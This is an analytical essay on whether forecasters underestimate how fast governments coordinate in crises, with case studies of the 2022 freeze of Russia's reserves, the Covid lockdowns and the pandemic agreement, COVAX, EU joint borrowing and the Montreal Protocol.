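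The United States could not have frozen Russia's reserves alone, because Russia had moved much of its money out of American reach after 2014. *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022), from OMFIF, a research group that studies central banks, put the American share at 7%. France and Germany together held more than 21%, gold made up about the same share, and China held around 14%. If Washington had acted alone, Russia could have sold its euros in Frankfurt or its yen in Tokyo and bought roubles with the proceeds. Russia could have done the same with any major currency left out of the freeze, so the allies needed the euro area, Britain and Japan to take part. Bruegel (2022) also lists Canada and Australia among those that blocked the reserves.

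According to most later accounts, the allies froze about half of Russia's reserves of some $630 billion, or roughly $300 billion. Gold and the Chinese holdings were out of reach, which leaves at most about 65%, close to the two-thirds that the Financial Times attributes to OMFIF. On the night of the announcement, a White House official said the measure covered "all of it".

### Whether anyone foresaw the freeze

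There are dated statements to check about SWIFT, but the evidence on the reserves is mostly testimony from afterwards. Brian O'Toole, a former US Treasury adviser on sanctions, told Capital Monitor in March that such measures "would have been unthinkable just a few weeks ago". In *An unprecedented response to Russia's war in Ukraine*, written in the first days of the war, the sanctions scholar Maria Shagina called their quick implementation unexpected. *Unmatched Levels of Sanctions Coordination* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, acknowledges that the EU's speed "went beyond most of our expectations".

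These are memories, but they deserve some weight, because hindsight bias pushes people to claim they saw an event coming, and these three said they did not. Still, "unthinkable", like Wilkinson and colleagues' "close to impossible", is too vague to score.

Russia's own portfolio is better evidence, because Russia had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Swapping dollars for euros and yen protects a country if the United States acts alone, but not if Europe and Japan join in. Moscow had evidently judged joint action unlikely or not worth preparing for. Lavrov later said nobody could have predicted the sanctions.

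There are two reasons not to give this evidence too much weight. First, Russia had few places to put that much money, since hardly any currencies outside the alliance are large and freely convertible. Second, the Kremlin forecast poorly that winter. American intelligence chiefs said Putin doubted the West would react forcefully, because energy prices were high and politics in France and Germany were changing.

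Officials also deliberately kept information from outsiders. Two Biden administration officials told Fortune that they had not initially presented the freeze to allied governments because they feared Russia would move its money. The Japan Times (2023) likewise describes a plan that the White House held closely to keep it secret from Russian intelligence. Because a freeze works only if the target doesn't expect it, a confident prediction by analysts in January could have led Russia to hide more of its reserves and given the allies less reason to act. The freeze's success depended partly on low public forecasts, so those forecasts are weak evidence that analysts generally underestimate governments.

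Accounts differ on how much the allies had planned the freeze. An official on the 28 February call said that the administration had been "talking about taking this action for months". The Financial Times reported that the idea had not been a priority before the war and came out of 72 hours of diplomacy. *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the option was so extreme that nobody on either side of the Atlantic had vetted it thoroughly, and that Yellen worried it would drive other countries away from the dollar. Officials like to appear prepared, so the accounts of improvisation are probably nearer the truth for the alliance as a whole, though a few people in Washington may well have had a plan. If so, the allies improvised a joint action remarkably fast, and the freeze is the best single piece of evidence that analysts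 underestimate how quickly states coordinate in a crisis.

### The war that analysts expected

Analysts' forecasts of the sanctions depended on how they expected the war to go. In *The world is at financial war*, Tooze (2022) wrote on 2 March that Western analysts had expected Ukraine to fold and sanctions to follow as punishment after a quick Russian victory. Ukraine's resistance, and the huge demonstrations in its support, made continuing business with Russia look indecent. He also thought it hard to tell how severe people had expected the sanctions to be.

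Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gave a reserve freeze a 5% chance if Kyiv fell quickly and a 60% chance if Ukraine held out, and thought a quick fall 85% likely. The overall forecast would be

0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 60% ≈ 13%.

Ukraine then holds out and the freeze happens. The forecast looks 87 points too low because the analyst misjudged the Ukrainian army, but the analyst's view of how governments behave may have been sound.

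The Financial Times gives a slightly different account, in which sources stress the horror of the attack and the fear that Russia would quickly overrun Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky told EU leaders on the first night that they might not see him again. In both accounts, events in the war moved governments further than their plans did.

### Officials and experts who expected severe sanctions

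Many people had said in advance that the response would be harsh. On 11 January Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, said that the allies had been working on sanctions for two and a half months, according to Ukrinform's *Nuland says U.S., allies in Europe preparing 'very painful' sanctions against Russia*. A State Department official told the Financial Times that senior officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members from November until the invasion. That is roughly 150 to 200 hours of talks before the invasion.

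On 25 January, an official in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022) promised that "the gradualism of the past is out" and that the allies would "start at the top of the escalation ladder and stay there". On 18 February, Singh said SWIFT would probably not be in the first package. A reporter asked him what had happened to starting at the maximum, and he answered that the prepared measures were among the most severe ever contemplated. The first package, on 24 February, was weaker than the official had forecast in January. It left out both SWIFT and the central bank, and the allies escalated over the next four days.

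Independent experts also expected heavy sanctions. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, in the journal Contemporary Security Policy, surveys the forecasts that prominent experts published in English between late 2021 and the invasion. Most thought an all-out attack improbable, and many reasoned that it would harm Russia too much through long fighting, isolation and sanctions. Alexandra Vacroux of Harvard stressed how badly a SWIFT ban would hurt in the short term. Harlan Ullman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the costs to Putin might be "unaffordable".

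These analysts were wrong about Moscow's choice because they underestimated how much risk the Russian leadership would accept and how badly it would misjudge the costs. The crowd on Metaculus did better on that point. It put the chance of an invasion at 35% in mid-December, 52% in mid-January and 75% on 19 February, according to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*.

This survey is strong evidence that experts did not generally expect a feeble response, but weaker evidence that they foresaw the actual one. Some of the statements describe what sanctions could do to Russia but give no indication of how likely governments were to impose them, and "heavy sanctions" is too vague to score as a prediction. Few people who wrote of isolation in January would have predicted frozen central bank reserves by day four.

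### The forecasts of Russia's collapse

Once the allies had acted, forecasters overestimated the damage to Russia's economy. In March 2022 the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, predicted that Russia's GDP would fall by 15% that year. In April the World Bank predicted a fall of 11.2%. Russia's statistics office reported a fall of 2.1% in February 2023, and later revised the figure to a smaller fall.

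Russia's economy shrank by about 13 percentage points less than the first forecast and 9 points less than the second. A fairer comparison also counts the growth that Russia lost. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund had expected Russia's economy to grow by 2.8% in 2022, so the shortfall was about 5 points, compared with the 14 implied by the World Bank's forecast.

These forecasts concern the damage from sanctions, not how quickly governments agreed on them, but the two are connected through energy. Oil and gas earned Russia about two-thirds of its export revenue and half of its budget, according to White House officials, and the allies had left them almost untouched. One European diplomat told Mattingly that sparing them was "the only way to keep the West together". Even the American ban on dealing with Russia's central bank came with a licence for energy transactions. High energy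 prices then kept money flowing into Russia, and within five weeks the rouble had recovered much of its lost value. Setting aside the measure that would have cost its own members most helped the coalition move quickly, but it also made the sanctions less damaging to Russia.

Capital Monitor reports a broad consensus on the day of the invasion that Western sanctions would have little or no effect, partly for lack of international coordination. That consensus was wrong about what governments would do next, but it was more accurate about Russia's GDP than the forecasts that replaced it.

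### The slower sanctions of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014. The EU had imposed travel bans and asset freezes on 21 people the day before, but did not restrict Russian state banks' access to its capital markets until 31 July, 135 days after the annexation. The destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on 17 July changed minds. A missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists hit the plane, killing 298 people, and the EU restricted the banks' access 14 days later.

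Singh worked on the American side of those sanctions. In a radio interview, WCBU's *Biden is promising crippling sanctions on Russia if it invades Ukraine* (2022), he said governments had moved in measured steps because nobody had sanctioned such a large and complex economy before. An official said on the January call that European banks were also in worse shape.

By 2022 much of that had changed, partly because of the slow response of 2014. Ministers cut the seven banks off from SWIFT by amending the EU regulation of July 2014. Singh and other officials who had worked on sanctions under President Obama were back in government and knew where Russia was vulnerable. The EU had also learned from its weak sanctions on Belarus, from which member states had won exemptions for their own industries, and this time von der Leyen's office ran the talks directly.

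In February 2022, an analyst who used the 2014 sanctions as a model would have predicted months of argument, while one who used the UN embargo on Iraq, which the Security Council imposed four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, would have predicted agreement within days. Neither precedent was obviously the better comparison.

### How the coalition has lasted

More than 30 countries joined the first sanctions or export controls, including some that rarely take part, such as Switzerland and Singapore. China, India and Brazil stayed out.

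EU members found it much harder to give up Russian energy. Their leaders agreed to ban most Russian oil at the end of May 2022, and the ban on crude arriving by sea took effect that December, more than nine months after the invasion. Hungary won an exemption for pipeline oil. Tooze had written on 2 March that a comprehensive blockade of Russian energy was "surely implausible", and he was right. Discussions of how analysts got 2022 wrong rarely mention his forecast of limited coordination.

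The freeze has remained in place. The EU's main economic sanctions lapse unless all 27 governments renew them every six months, which they did for years. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the income on the frozen assets. The allies diverged on new measures in 2025, when the EU adopted three packages before the Trump administration imposed its first major sanctions in October, against the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil.

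In December 2025 the EU used emergency powers to keep the reserves blocked indefinitely, which removed the need for unanimous renewals. Hungary and Slovakia objected. A week later EU leaders failed to agree on using the money to back a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium, where the securities depository Euroclear holds most of it, feared it would have to cover the legal costs, and the leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit instead. The allies had blocked the reserves in four days, but nearly four years later they still could not agree on what to do with them.

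## Lockdowns, border closures and the pandemic agreement

People who cite the Covid-19 pandemic as a case of fast coordination usually mean March 2020, when most rich countries closed schools and workplaces within about two weeks of one another. These governments acted in parallel rather than jointly, and many Western planners had misjudged what measures governments would impose at home. Joint projects had mixed results. The vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX missed its target, while the European Union agreed to borrow on a scale that Germany had long opposed. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which is still not in force.

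### What planners advised before 2020

In *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza*, Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues (2006) reviewed ways to slow a flu pandemic before a vaccine is ready. They found no historical observation or scientific study to support confining large groups of possibly infected people, and wrote that the measure "should be eliminated from serious consideration". One co-author, D. A. Henderson, had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. During Toronto's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, officials had asked about 30,000 people to stay at home because of fewer than 500 cases. Officials had to persuade each family and arrange its food.

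*Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), the World Health Organization's guidance on influenza, sorts 18 measures by how severe a pandemic would have to be to justify them. It is more permissive than the 2006 reviewers about closures, but almost as firm about quarantine and borders.

| Measure | Inglesby and colleagues | WHO, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of people exposed to infection | Against | Against in all circumstances |
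| Closing borders or airports | Against | Against, except perhaps for small island nations |
| Closing schools | 10 to 14 days, unless other meeting places close too | In a pandemic of high severity |
| Closing workplaces | Healthy people should keep working | In a pandemic of extraordinary severity |
| Limiting travel within a country | Against closing air or rail hubs | In a pandemic of extraordinary severity |

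Other American planners were more willing to intervene. In 2007 the CDC, the federal public health agency, issued interim guidance on which measures communities might use at each level of pandemic severity, when to start them and how long to keep them.

This advice is weak evidence of what Inglesby and colleagues expected governments to do. They noted that some officials were still considering mandatory quarantine, so they knew that governments might ignore them. WHO (2026) still suggests not quarantining travellers on arrival in a flu pandemic, even though many governments quarantined them during Covid. Inglesby and colleagues were also writing about influenza, in which one patient's contacts fall ill within two to four days, leaving little time to find and isolate them.

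Governments' own plans are better evidence, because officials had to decide which measures to prepare. British plans described widespread deaths in a pandemic as "inevitable" and aimed to manage the casualties, according to The Independent's report on the first findings of the UK's public inquiry, *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The website UnHerd quotes evidence to the inquiry that "there were no guidelines for when a lockdown should be implemented". If officials had expected to order a lockdown, they would presumably have written such guidelines.

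Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had already had outbreaks of other coronaviruses, and they had plans for quarantine and for scaling up testing and contact tracing, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The countries that made the misjudgement were therefore mainly those that had prepared for flu.

### What British advisers thought possible

The closest thing to a forecast about lockdown in Europe comes from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who sat on SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group. In an interview published in The Times on 25 December (Whipple, 2020, *Professor Neil Ferguson*) and quoted by UnHerd (2020), he recalled the advisers' reaction to China's lockdowns: "We couldn't get away with it in Europe, we thought". Then Italy locked down, "and we realised we could".

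That is a judgement about what European democracies would accept, the kind needed to assess the claim about forecasters. But Ferguson recalled it most of a year later and gave no date or probability. Like the sanctions specialists' admissions of surprise in 2022, it deserves some weight but cannot be scored.

In early 2020 many people were also wrong about the disease itself. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* collects examples, including a 31 January tweet in which Vox asked whether the outbreak would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." People who expected a mild illness had no reason to expect a lockdown, just as analysts who expected Ukraine to collapse had less reason to expect a reserve freeze.

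Published forecasts may also have been more cautious than private ones. Zucker writes that Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, told her family in early February to plan for quarantine but held back in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. If many commentators did the same, the written record makes experts look more surprised than they were.

### Two weeks in March

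China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country on 9 March, Spain followed on the 14th and France on the 17th, and Boris Johnson told Britons to stay at home on the 23rd. The British order took legal effect three days later.

*The global viralization of policies* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote, 2021) found that 165 of 186 countries had closed their schools nationally by 1 June 2020. On average, countries closed schools 15 days after their first reported case, and 14 countries did so before reporting any cases. The dates of first cases had a standard deviation of 18 days, but the dates of closure had a standard deviation of only 7 days around an average of 17 March. If each government had waited a fixed time after its first case, the closures would have been as spread out as the cases.

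Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, looked for the cause of this bunching among 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They found that almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks. They modelled how quickly countries closed schools and workplaces, cancelled public events, restricted movement and ran information campaigns between 15 January and 30 March, counting a measure once it applied nationwide.

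Their model estimates a hazard, which is the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted a measure do so on a given day:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here t is the number of days since the country's first confirmed case, and h₀ is a baseline rate that all countries share. Each x is a fact about the country, such as its hospital beds, its deaths so far or the number of countries in its region that have already acted, and the matching β is the estimated effect of that fact. Raising e to the power β gives the hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate changes when x goes up by one, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

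Each additional country in the region that had adopted a measure was associated with a 32% higher chance that a government would adopt it on a given day (hazard ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). By that estimate, a government with five adopters in its region was about four times as likely to act on a given day as one with none (1.32⁵ ≈ 4). A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly, and the main results held when confirmed cases replaced deaths. More densely populated countries acted faster. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but responded more to their neighbours' decisions.

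Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed one another's lead. The data are consistent with this, but they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that neighbours acted together because the epidemic reached them together. The model controls for reported deaths and the time since the first case, but governments in mid-March were reacting to what they feared was coming. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, British officials knew by 13 March that true infections were several times higher than they had estimated. A government that looked at Italy's hospitals and expected the same in its own within two weeks was learning from a neighbour rather than merely imitating it, but the model would not distinguish the two.

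*The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that many national pandemic plans already included school closures, so countries could have closed schools at the same time simply by following similar plans. Border closures were not in the plans, so their spread is better evidence that governments were watching one another.

Governments closed borders against the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO), which they had set up to give such advice. On 30 January the WHO's emergency committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, and the next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. On 11 March President Trump suspended travel from most of Europe, and EU leaders complained that he had not consulted them. Six days later the leaders agreed to close the EU's own external borders to non-essential travel. By May, according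 to the UN tourism agency, about three-quarters of the world's destinations had closed their borders to international tourists.

Countries' responses resembled each other less over a longer period. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, followed 173 countries until October 2021 and found significant regional differences in strictness that infection numbers only partly explained. Richer countries responded sooner and with milder rules than poorer ones.

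How fast the response looks depends on which event the count starts from. Johnson's order came 14 days after Italy's national lockdown but 53 days after the WHO declared an international emergency. The UK inquiry judged the response too slow. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports its findings that a lockdown had become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. So British advisers underestimated how drastic the government's response would be, even though it came late.

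### Whether copying counts as coordination

States that copy one another are acting in parallel, and for some forecasting questions it does not matter whether they have also signed an agreement. For example, to predict in February 2020 how many European countries would close their schools by April, a forecaster needed to foresee that the countries' decisions would influence one another, perhaps as a threshold cascade, in which each state acts once enough others have.

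The difference between copying and coordinating affects what the lockdowns can teach about other measures. A lockdown protects a country's hospitals even if its neighbours stay open, so each government had a reason to act alone once it believed the danger was real and thought the public would comply. Giving vaccine doses to another country leaves fewer at home, and the benefit depends largely on what other governments do. Copying can spread lockdowns quickly, but it gives governments much less reason to share vaccines. In early March 2020, France and Germany restricted mask exports while Italy was asking for help, and both soon followed Italy in closing their schools.

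Copying can also get the timing wrong. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that governments that follow others may lock down too early or too late for their own epidemics. Governments coordinating deliberately could have staggered their measures, or shared ventilators and staff between countries whose epidemics peaked at different times. The lockdowns are good evidence that parallel action can be fast and surprising, but very weak evidence about coalition measures or binding agreements.

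### COVAX

The WHO and two partner organisations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines in bulk and distribute them fairly, regardless of what each country could afford. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Britain gave its first vaccinations outside a trial on 8 December 2020, and Ghana received the first COVAX shipment 11 weeks later. COVAX delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, so it had delivered less than half of its target by the deadline.

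A target is partly a way of raising money, but COVAX's managers also published supply forecasts. In September 2021, they expected about 1.4 billion doses to be available by the end of the year. Deliveries fell short of that by more than 400 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a dose can be available some time before it is delivered, but the forecasters clearly overestimated joint action, whereas the claim about crises predicts that they would underestimate it.

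A post on the newsletter theoptionspace compares several disasters to ask whether an AI accident would lead to treaties. It says the pandemic response suffered from poor coordination, supply-chain failures and vaccine nationalism. Wealthy governments had bought early doses for themselves. India, whose largest vaccine manufacturer was a main supplier to COVAX, held back exports in spring 2021 as its own epidemic worsened. The post argues that politicians understood the problem clearly but put their own voters first. Scientists cooperated much better than governments, sharing genetic data as the virus spread and developing vaccines quickly.

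### The European Union's joint borrowing

The EU's recovery fund is probably the joint measure of the pandemic that best supports the optimists. On 25 March 2020 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Italy and Spain, called for the EU to issue common debt. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed this, and a summit the next day did not settle the dispute. On 28 March Ursula von der Leyen dismissed the word "coronabond" as little more than a slogan.

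Angela Merkel, Germany's chancellor, then changed her position. On 18 May she and President Macron proposed that the European Commission borrow €500 billion for a fund that would give out grants. Nine days later the Commission proposed €750 billion. When Merkel arrived at the July summit, she said that the differences were still very large and that she could not predict a result. After four days of argument, the leaders agreed on 21 July to the full €750 billion, €390 billion of it in grants.

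Anyone who had extrapolated from the March summit would have been badly wrong by July, but it is harder to find a recorded forecast that failed. Von der Leyen was describing a disagreement at the time, and Merkel declined to make a forecast in July. The most quotable prediction is from 2012, when Merkel reportedly told German lawmakers that Europe would not have full joint liability for debt as long as she lived. In the 2020 scheme, the Commission borrows and member states back the debt through their contributions to the EU budget, so no country guarantees the whole sum. Like Singh's remark about SWIFT, her prediction was correct as worded, though few people who remembered it would have expected €750 billion of common borrowing.

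The fund also took longer to start than the July headlines suggested. All 27 member states had to ratify the decision that let the Commission borrow, so the fund is closer to a binding agreement than to a coalition measure like the sanctions on Russia. They finished at the end of May 2021. The Commission sold its first bonds in June and began paying governments in August, more than a year after the announcement.

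### The pandemic agreement

WHO member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading. This was 21 months after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. Earlier outbreaks had led to less. After SARS, states revised the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and after the 2014 Ebola epidemic they produced no new binding agreement.

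The negotiators missed their deadline, the May 2024 meeting of the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members gather each year. The Assembly gave them up to another year. At the same meeting, it amended the International Health Regulations, and the amendments came into force in September 2025. Amending the existing rules was easier partly because changes bind every member that does not opt out, whereas a new treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

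The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. But the agreement gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and the United States, which had announced its withdrawal from the WHO that January, is not taking part.

States also left the hardest subject, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make from them. The disagreement is largely about who gives what first. Companies and wealthy countries want the data quickly, while many poorer countries, remembering their unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines, want legal guarantees before they share it.

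The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African states and the EU each put forward a model. Both models include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. They differ on who holds the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and on when a company's obligation to share the benefits begins. A further round in September ended without consensus. Delegates said that the mood was calm and that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The same month, one of the original accord's negotiators warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*).

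The official timetable has therefore been too optimistic twice, in 2024 and in 2026. Deadlines are a way of putting pressure on negotiators, so missing them is only weak evidence of what anyone really expected. The Assembly had allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026 if the talks finished ahead of time. In the one sceptical forecast on record, Buder wrote in July that people close to the negotiations thought this unlikely. They have been right so far, as the member states reaffirmed on 13 November that they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

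Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to come into force. Even if the negotiators meet the new deadline, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after Italy's lockdown.

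## Binding treaties: the ozone layer and nuclear accidents

Governments have settled some binding agreements much faster than the pandemic agreement. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone, in September 1987, nine months after formal talks began. A year earlier they had adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl explosion.

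Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, threatened this ozone. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing destroys them in the lower atmosphere. Once they drift high enough, sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

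### Thirteen years or nine months

The National Security Archive (2024), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, counts nine months from the opening of formal talks to the treaty. Counting from Molina and Rowland's paper gives thirteen years, and other reasonable starting points fall in between.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland publish their theory | 1974 | 13 years |
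| The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) opens treaty talks | January 1982 | 5 years 8 months |
| A conference in Vienna ends without limits on CFCs | March 1985 | 2 years 6 months |
| British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | May 1985 | 2 years 4 months |
| Talks on limits resume in Geneva | December 1986 | 9 months |

The claim about crises is about how quickly states respond to a trigger, so the count has to start from an event that governments did not schedule. Governments chose the date of the Geneva talks after years of studies and workshops. Of the five starting points, only the 1974 paper and the report of the ozone hole were not scheduled by governments. The paper set out a theory that nobody could yet confirm, so the ozone hole is the best candidate for a trigger, which gives a response time of 28 months. Calling it a trigger is still generous, because the harm from ozone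 loss built up gradually.

The nine-month figure is not comparable with figures for other talks timed from their opening, because the ozone talks began before the Geneva session in December 1986. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Position Paper* (1987), written for the April round, calls them "resumed negotiations", and Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* counted nearly five years of talks. Timed from January 1982, the ozone talks took 68 months, longer than the 41 months that pandemic negotiators took from the decision to negotiate to the adoption of a text.

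The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels from that July and required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

### The first talks fail

A UNEP working group met seven times between January 1982 and January 1985 and could not agree on how to limit CFCs. The United States, which had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, joined Canada and the Nordic countries in offering a choice of four options aimed mainly at spray cans. The European Economic Community (EEC), then the leading producer, proposed a ceiling on production capacity.

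UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records the American expert's objection that the European ceiling was far above actual production, so irreparable damage might occur before the ceiling had any effect. The EEC's expert replied that the other plan amounted to a ban on CFCs in spray cans and required nothing more of countries that already had such a ban. Both criticisms were largely fair, since each side wanted the world to adopt the rule it already had at home.

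The working group sent both texts to Vienna, where a conference in March 1985 adopted a convention on research and cooperation that did not limit CFCs. Anyone forecasting from that result would reasonably have expected several more years of stalemate.

### What people expected

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, is the main source for the view that the Montreal Protocol surprised people. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that when the talks began "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed", and that knowledgeable observers had long thought a treaty impossible. In a 2001 address, he also said that few observers in 1986 and 1987 had believed governments could agree on strong controls.

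He was recalling these opinions 14 and 18 years later and named none of the observers. He may well be right, but a negotiator has an obvious reason to remember his success as improbable. Memory can also fail on simpler matters. Robert Reinstein, another American negotiator, said in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired diplomats, that developing countries, including South Korea, were absent from Montreal. But UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists South Korea, China, Brazil, Egypt and many others as participants.

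The dated statements from 1987 are mostly optimistic:

- **1 May.** Delegates leaving the Geneva talks expected to sign an agreement in September, Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported.
- **May.** Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a memo by a senior American diplomat, put the countries "within reach of agreement".
- **16 July.** The deputy secretary of state told the White House that the countries were "well on our way" to one, in a letter from the U.S. State Department (1987).
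- **August.** New Zealand's negotiator, Tom Clarkson, saw a "very definite commitment" to sign, according to Papers Past's *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, a newspaper report from the time.
- **8 September.** Diplomats in Montreal warned that a late American proposal could endanger the treaty, Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported. It would have given every country that made at least 10% of the world's CFCs a potential veto over when the treaty took effect.

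Only the last of these forecasts was too pessimistic, and governments adopted the protocol eight days after it. The others came from participants in the talks, who had reason to sound hopeful, and date from the final five months, when agreement was already close. They are therefore poor evidence of what outsiders thought in 1985 or 1986. But they do not support the claim that recorded forecasts were too pessimistic, and the pessimism that would support that claim comes from later recollections.

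Forecasts of the treaty's strength could have been too low or too high. The draft that delegates took home on 1 May provided for a freeze and a 20% cut, less than the final 50%. The American opening proposal, in December 1986, had called for cuts of up to 95%.

Wanting talks to fail is different from predicting that they will, so opposition to the treaty, which people also cite, is not in itself evidence of pessimism. In Europe, chemical company executives often sat on official delegations. Benedick's team came across an EEC negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

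In Washington, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led officials who wanted to drop the second stage of cuts, which would raise the total from 20% to 50%. He also suggested that the public could cope with ozone loss by wearing hats and dark glasses. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost, and that the further cut would prevent another 78,700. President Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within days he approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported. The National Security Archive writes that his acceptance of the second stage surprised even insiders. Their surprise is the closest the ozone case comes to a failed forecast, though it concerned one government's decision rather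 than an agreement between states.

### Why nine months were enough

The Vienna conference had set a timetable but no limits. At the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a resolution to continue work on a protocol. The resolution, published on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl, authorised UNEP to call a conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987". European industry opposed the idea and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic", Benedick wrote in a 1991 book quoted in Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). When delegates met in December 1986, they already had a fifth revised draft and the reports of a workshop comparing ways to control CFCs.

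American law gave companies in the United States a reason to want a treaty. In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not need proof of harm. The State Department warned in 1987 that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American firms alone. A lobby of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs had accepted international controls in September 1986. Militello argues in *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) that the protocol served to impose on other countries a level of protection the United States already had.

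Accounts differ on how close the substitutes were. theoptionspace says that DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, had already developed profitable alternatives, and that this turned the company from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. But in September 1987 a DuPont spokeswoman said that production was five to seven years away, that the alternatives would cost two to five times as much, and that the treaty's cuts were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. By her estimate, the substitutes would arrive between 1992 and 1994, well before the 50% cut was due.

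Benedick says that the targets were at first beyond the best available technology, but that the certainty of a shrinking CFC market made research worthwhile. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit.

Negotiators still had to agree on what to limit. The Europeans wanted to control only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so they could have met a production limit by cutting exports and kept their own customers supplied. The Americans wanted to control consumption, which the protocol defines as

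consumption = production + imports − exports.

Reinstein recalled that he and a friend at the European Commission agreed over dinner and too much beer that the treaty would limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it, and the two men then promised to consult their governments.

Trade limits made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to ban imports of products containing CFCs. Reinstein gave the example of refrigerators. CFC substitutes were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so without a ban, manufacturers in a country outside the treaty could have undersold everyone else. He said every country eventually joined and members never had to impose the restrictions.

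The first step was also modest. Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts by ten years, and the Soviet Union could finish plants it was already building. Industrial countries could exceed their production limits to supply poorer ones. An American environmental campaigner estimated the real reduction at 35%.

In return for these concessions, members accepted a procedure for tightening the limits. They would review the science in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could deepen the cuts. The decision would bind all members after six months, without new ratification.

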